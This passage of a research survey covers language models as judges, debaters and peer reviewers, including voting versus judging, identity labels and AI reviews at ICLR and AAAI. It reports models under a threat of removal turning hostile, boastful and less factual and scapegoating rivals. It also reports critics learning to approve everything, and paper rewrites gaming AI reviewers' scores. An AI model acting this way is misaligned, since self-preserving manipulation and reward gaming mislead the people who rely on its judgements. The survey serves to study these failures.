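Open review beat voting by 1.1 points but cost twice as much. For each of the three group methods, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the first five was 13 to 14 percentage points higher than the share with a right final answer. When the most common first answer was wrong but a minority had the right one, open review ended with the most common answer 73% of the time. Forcing groups to talk for six rounds used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single answer, with no consistent gain.

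To find out when a judge could prevent this loss, Ji and colleagues replayed 81,390 stored sets of eight answers. Every method chose from the same sets, so any difference came from the method of selection. A majority vote was right 63.8% of the time and the judge's top choice 69.0%. Combining the two reached 70.9%. In the combined rule, an answer's vote has the weight

$$w_i=(8-i)^t$$

where $i$ is its place in the judge's ranking, counted here from 0 for the best, and $t$ sets how much the ranking matters. With $t=0$, every vote counts equally. Suppose three answers say A and five say B, and the judge places the A answers first, second and fifth. With $t=2$, A gets 64 + 49 + 16 = 129 and B gets 36 + 25 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 75, so the minority wins.

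The judge helped most when the right answer was present but outnumbered. On questions where more than 62.5% of all the model's stored answers were right, using the judge's top choice instead of a vote lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. With two candidates, the judge beat voting by 13.5 points, but with 14 or 16 there was no clear difference, because the candidates usually included enough right answers to win a vote.

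A judge can add little when the candidate answers are better. Ji and colleagues collected 16 answers per question from another model, Mimo v2.5, with and without its optional reasoning. Without reasoning, a vote among the answers was right 20.3% of the time and DeepSeek's top choice 57.7%. With reasoning, the figures were 61.8% and 64.8%. Voting on answers written with reasoning therefore worked better than having DeepSeek judge answers written without it.

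The 37-point gain on the hasty answers is probably unusual. Each attempt's prompt included an instruction to consider a different option, so that the answers would be more varied. A model that answers without reasoning may often just pick that option, which would split the votes and leave more errors for a judge to correct.

The judge was also least reliable when right answers were rare, which is when a reliable judge would have been most useful. When they were very rare, DeepSeek ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Mimo's rankings of DeepSeek's answers also became less accurate as right answers became rarer, so using a judge from another developer did not remove the problem. Because all the answers in a set came from one model, the study can't show whether a judge favours one model's answers over another's.

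### Hiding who wrote each answer

In a typical debate, the prompt tells a model which answer is its own and which came from another agent. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested what happens without these labels. They ran groups of five copies of a model, each of which saw its own previous answer and one peer's. When the two differ, a copy that ignores the labels should on average adopt the peer's answer as often as it keeps its own, because both come from the same model. The researchers measured the effect of the labels as

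$$(\text{adopts peer's}-\text{keeps own})_{\text{labelled}}-(\text{adopts peer's}-\text{keeps own})_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time when the answers were labeled. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, so labels widened the gap by 58.4 points. Across five models and four datasets, labels made models more likely to favor the peer's answer in 18 of 20 model-dataset pairs. Both exceptions involved Mistral 7B.

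The opposite happened when judges graded work labelled as their own: the label raised the score. A debate prompt, unlike a grading prompt, invites a model to revise its answer, which may encourage it to defer.

Hiding the labels also made Qwen 64% less likely to give up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to accept a correction. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern for most models. In the medical experiment by Ji and colleagues, the judge that saw anonymous evidence chose a popular wrong answer in 60% of the cases where a minority was right, compared with 73% under open review. The anonymous version also hid how many models supported each answer, so anonymity may not explain the difference.

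None of these experiments tests whether reviewers vote differently when they know which company's model wrote an answer. Testing this would require a mixed group to review the same answers with and without developers' names.

### Leniency and hostility

The reviewers who approved wrong solutions in the experiment by Xu and colleagues had nothing to gain from being harsh. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models a reason to be harsh by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 that only one participant could win and that the loser would disappear from the platform. Another model then scored the participants' texts for hostile or boastful language. The table shows average scores for persuasive essays, where higher means more of the behaviour.

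| Setting | Boasting | Inflammatory tone | Attacks on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Threat of removal | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.17 |
| Threat, with feedback from an outside judge | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Threat, with peers voting out the worst | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.69 |

The threat also lowered the essays' factuality score from 0.50 to 0.26. The score recovered to 0.36 when an outside judge commented on the quality of each proposal. A judge that openly favoured one participant made several models more flattering.

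Peer voting made the essays calmer, about as much as the outside judge did, but the votes themselves became more hostile. Between the first and third rounds, the votes' score for scapegoating (running down a rival to save oneself) rose from 0.08 to 0.42, and their score for openly wanting to win rose from 0.05 to 0.80. The essays may also have seemed calmer partly because the models usually voted out Claude Opus 4 first, and it was the most inflammatory writer under threat.

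Ma and colleagues argue that the votes mainly reflected quality, because the models that survived longest also ranked higher on a public leaderboard. This ranking is weak evidence about these essays, since the leaderboard measures general chat and the researchers had no independent grade for each essay.

The voting rule also made mutual leniency impossible, because every voter had to name a worst proposal. In the *CoMAS* variant that rewarded critics for agreeing, models learned to approve everything. The two experiments differ in many ways, but they suggest that peer judging has no fixed tendency toward leniency or harshness, and that the incentives matter more.

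No experiment described here tests whether models exchange favourable reviews. In the procedure used by Xu and colleagues, each model writes its reviews before reading the ones it receives, so it can't respond to a generous review with one of its own. A test would need to have the same models review one another repeatedly, let them approve every answer, and compare groups that can see who reviewed them with groups that can't.

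## AI reviews of research papers

At large machine-learning conferences, three or four researchers usually review and score each submission. The authors reply in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision. ICLR, one of the biggest, publishes its reviews and scores even for rejected papers, so researchers can compare a model's verdicts with human ones.

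Conferences have used language models to advise human reviewers, to write an extra review alongside the human ones, and to decide which papers go forward. The evidence is strongest for advising reviewers, which a large randomised trial has tested.

### Advice to human reviewers

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) built an AI agent for ICLR 2025 that commented on reviews instead of papers. It looked for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted comments, and further copies merged them, removed errors and trivial points, and formatted the result. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

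The researchers split the papers at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would get feedback. Across all three, 22,467 reviews were assigned to get feedback and 22,364 served as controls. Of the reviews assigned to get feedback, the agent posted comments on 18,946 and found nothing to improve in 2,692. For the other 829, its comments failed automatic quality checks.

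Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% figure excludes reviews that needed no feedback, while the control group still includes such reviews. Reviewers revised at least 22.4% of all the reviews assigned to feedback, so the effect could be as small as 13 percentage points instead of 17.

Two AI researchers then compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The sample came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result describes people who followed most of the advice. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which length biased people's ratings of reviews.

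One measurement in the trial used the same model as generator and evaluator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the suggestions to reviewers, and the researchers also used it to count how many were adopted. By its count, reviewers who revised their reviews adopted 12,222 of the 18,322 suggestions they received. The researchers validated this method, but the count is still less reliable than the revision rates, which only require comparing two versions of a text.

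The advice had little visible effect on decisions. Conferences accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about three percentage points in the acceptance rate. Average scores did not differ significantly either.

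Reviewers also use AI on their own initiative. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that those reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper and raised its probability of acceptance by 3.1%. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for its quality, but lenient reviewers may also be more likely to use AI, which could explain part of the difference in scores.

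### An AI review beside the human ones

AAAI, another large AI conference, gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system. A frontier model examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, with tools for running code and searching the web. It then criticised and rewrote its own draft review. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

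Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI review was clearly labeled and gave no score or recommendation. In an optional survey, authors, reviewers and chairs rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows the average advantage of AI reviews over human ones. Negative numbers mean the AI reviews did worse.

| Quality of the review | Advantage of AI reviews |
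|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The survey drew 5,834 responses, but the mix of respondents differed between the two kinds of review. Programme committee members, who review the papers, supplied 65% of the 2,009 responses about AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of the 3,825 about human reviews. The averages therefore partly compare reviewers with authors. Authors also preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Some may have resented low scores from human reviewers, and the AI reviews gave no scores. Only 575 responses came from authors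 rating an AI review, a small and self-selected group for so many papers.

Of all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found a concern that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

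Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in published papers. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Its lowest rate was 45%, for errors about a paper's significance. A language model also judged whether each review had caught the error, so the test can't reveal types of error that models neither plant nor detect.

Other studies test whether AI reviews are better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in most blind comparisons.

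The biologist Heng Li criticised both comparisons in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). The AI judge, ChatGPT, and the AI reviewer, Claude Opus, come from different developers but may still have similar preferences in reviews. The editors' verdicts are better evidence against that explanation, though Li argues that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to judge the reviews' scientific depth. King and Worthington cite two journal studies with opposite results. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers of 119 articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven qualities.

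### What agreement with human reviewers can prove

Most research on AI reviewers measures them against human scores or decisions, which are unreliable. In 2014, the NeurIPS conference had two independent committees review the same papers, and they reached different decisions on about 25%. By comparison, two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would differ on 37.5%. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that the two committees again differed substantially when NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers.

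Discussion among reviewers doesn't necessarily make their verdicts more consistent. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* describes an experiment in which grant reviewers on the same panel agreed more after talking, while separate panels agreed less with each other. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would reach the same verdict.

A model can even agree with people better than they agree with one another while ignoring quality. Suppose that 20% of the variation in human scores comes from a paper's quality, 20% from a taste for polished writing that all reviewers share, and 60% from individual noise. If the three are unrelated, two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The correlation between a human score and a model that measures only polish is

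$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.20}\times\sqrt{1}}\approx0.45$$

A model that measured only quality, and did so perfectly, would also get 0.45. Agreement alone can't tell the two models apart.

The comparison becomes more misleading if researchers average the human scores first, because averaging four reviewers removes much of the noise. The model that measures only polish then agrees with the average at 0.60, while two individual reviewers still agree with each other at 0.40. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found a similar problem on software tasks, where pooling the labels of people who disagreed often made model judges appear to match or surpass them.

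Agreement with people is still useful for predicting a conference's decisions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) had three models review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. All three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none reproduced the human reviewers' distinction between papers accepted as posters and the smaller group chosen for talks. Such a model might help sort papers roughly, but would be less useful for picking the best ones.

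Planting errors in papers avoids the need for human scores. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four models 200 articles from leading journals, with and without a serious flaw added. The models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles. Human reviewers often request major revisions too, so this doesn't prove that the models were too harsh. The differences between models are harder to justify, since one recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of these articles and another for all of them.

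Even when the errors in a paper are planted, a judge has to decide whether a review has identified them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a panel of language models as the judge. One of the researchers checked 132 of the panel's decisions, all on a single paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel credited a review with finding an error and the researcher did not. Five disagreements are too few to establish a bias, but they are in the direction we would expect if model judges are lenient toward model reviewers.

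### Panels that miss the same weaknesses

A conference might hope to correct one model's oversights by adding more models. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. It compared the models with the human record at four stages: the first reviews, the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision.

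Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. If human errors were uncorrelated and each model were as accurate as one person, the effective-votes formula in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* would give an average error correlation between models of 0.24 to 0.33.

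Even pooled, the eight models' reviews did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. Some of those weaknesses may not have been real, and this measure does not count valid concerns that only the models raised. The correlated errors have a similar limitation, because an "error" here is a departure from human ratings. If all eight models correctly recognised a merit that most human reviewers missed, this would count as a shared error.

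After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). This resembles the convergence in groups of models answering exam questions. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses and instructions against conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

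Panels look more useful when their task is to find definite errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

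This is consistent with the result from Wei and colleagues. An error joins a pooled list if even one reviewer finds it, so adding reviewers can only lengthen the list, whereas an average score becomes more accurate only if the reviewers' mistakes partly cancel. A longer list may also contain more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

Even a large pool of models can miss some errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open models, tested 11 models on mathematical papers with 717 known issues, and together they found 645. All 11 missed 21 of the 131 places where a claim in the prose went beyond what the mathematics supported. On average, a model found 35% of these places, so if the models' misses had been independent, all 11 would have missed at most about one.

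### Letting models decide

Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as area chairs. Newsroom America reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. These figures count only papers on which every model disagreed with the decision, so they are not the average error rates of individual models. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper the conference had rejected after reading AI reviews, while a majority recommended rejecting it after reading the human ones.

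The comparison favours the human reviews because the conference based its decision on them, so they would help a model predict the outcome even if they were wrong. A fairer test would also give the models reviews from a second, independent group of people. Since two human committees can disagree on a quarter of papers, an AI decision that differs from the conference's is not necessarily a mistake.

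At the Agents4Science 2025 conference, AI agents were the primary authors and AI models were the first reviewers. Three models scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). Papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The experts accepted 48 of the 79 papers they received, or 61%.

People rejected nearly two in five of the papers that the models had passed. This could reflect lenient AI reviewers, stricter human standards or limited space at the conference. The experts did not assess the 174 papers below the cut-off, so nobody knows how many good ones the models rejected. It is also unclear whether the AI reviewers favoured AI-written work, because the conference had no comparable human-written papers for them to score.

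### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for such a preference in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and called a text AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. The table shows average ICLR ratings in 2024 and 2025, on a ten-point scale.

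| Paper | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews scored both AI-assisted and other papers higher than other reviews did, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area barely changed this estimate (0.376, 95% confidence interval 0.221 to 0.532). *K-Bench* uses the same difference-in-differences measure to detect self-preference.

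After controlling for paper quality, Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews appeared to favour AI-assisted papers because such reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and a larger share of AI-assisted papers were weak. Suppose an AI-assisted review adds one point to every weak paper and nothing to a strong one. If 25% of human-written papers and 63% of AI-assisted papers are weak, the average bonuses are 0.25 and 0.63, as in the table, without any preference for AI writing.

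The double difference fails here because it works only when a judge's leniency doesn't depend on quality. Other tests of self-preference that use the double difference could have the same problem if one author's answers are much weaker than another's.

This is good evidence against a large bias in reviews that people wrote with AI help. It is weaker evidence about models reviewing alone, because a person could still choose or change the score in those reviews. Sharma and colleagues also generated complete reviews with models and found that the ratings were too similar to distinguish good papers from bad ones. The word-frequency method was based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it may have missed text by other models.

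In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested fully automatic reviewers on 100 human-written ICLR submissions across ten topics and on papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. GPT-5.5 reviewed both sets in a simulated process with rebuttals and an area chair, and the researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three reviewers scored the AI-written papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of ten.

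The DeepSeek models predicted their results instead of running experiments, so the researchers capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper. The cap was meant to keep the AI-written papers from winning through better results. It does not control for the quality of the idea or the clarity of the writing.

On the 15 pairs with the widest gap in AI scores, human judges preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their judgements. With so few pairs, this is too close to an even split to show that the human-written papers were better, but it doesn't support the models' higher scores for the AI-written ones.

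DeepSeek's bias toward its own writing can't explain the whole pattern, since reviewer models from OpenAI and Google showed it too. The pattern looks more like the general preference for machine-written text that Laurito and colleagues found when testing product descriptions.

Rewriting the same paper is a cleaner test. In *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite submissions and found that AI reviewers' scores could rise significantly. According to *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), they used 60 randomly chosen papers, and the changes were mostly stylistic, with no new experiments. Some of the increase may be deserved, because clear writing is part of a good paper. But authors could use the same method to raise their scores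 without improving the research, much as a generator in training learns to write answers that its judge scores highly.

### Training a reviewer on a model's rewards

The reviewer models in these studies were general-purpose, but developers have also begun to train specialised reviewers, sometimes with another model supplying the standard. In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to identify a weakness in a paper and suggest how to fix it. They started with about 40,000 criticisms from real reviews, each matched to the reply from the reviewed paper's authors, which often shows how to address the problem.

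GPT-5.4 had a part in every stage of the training:

- It rewrote each criticism as a clear claim with suggestions for revision, using the authors' reply as a guide. Human auditors found 84.8% of a sample of 500 acceptable.
- Qwen learned to imitate 90% of these examples.
- For the other 10%, GPT-5.4 wrote a separate rubric for each weakness, after seeing a human-written reference, one of its own and several attempts by Qwen.
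- Qwen then wrote eight answers at a time, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that scored well on the rubric. Breaking one of the rubric's strict rules reduced the reward to zero.

This arrangement risks preference leakage if a GPT model also judges the result. Ma and colleagues report that their results held up with independent model judges, which makes a preference peculiar to one judge less likely but doesn't rule out one that the judges share.

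The results of the human evaluation were more mixed. People found that the trained model gave more useful guidance for revision but still fell short on technical accuracy. This may be because a rubric can easily reward a specific, well-placed suggestion, while checking that the suggestion is correct may require understanding the whole paper. The main training data also contained only weaknesses that a reviewer had raised, so it included no examples where the right response was to find nothing wrong. The researchers tested this ability separately, on 360 cases in which the paper did not support the criticism.

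Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid using a model's opinion as the reward in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*. Their AI reviewer gets a higher reward when its review is close in meaning to an expert's, follows the required structure and cites papers that it found in a search. The citation check needs no judge, because a program can compare each reference with the search log. Closeness to an expert's review is a weaker standard, because another model measures it and the reward can penalise a correct criticism that the expert missed.
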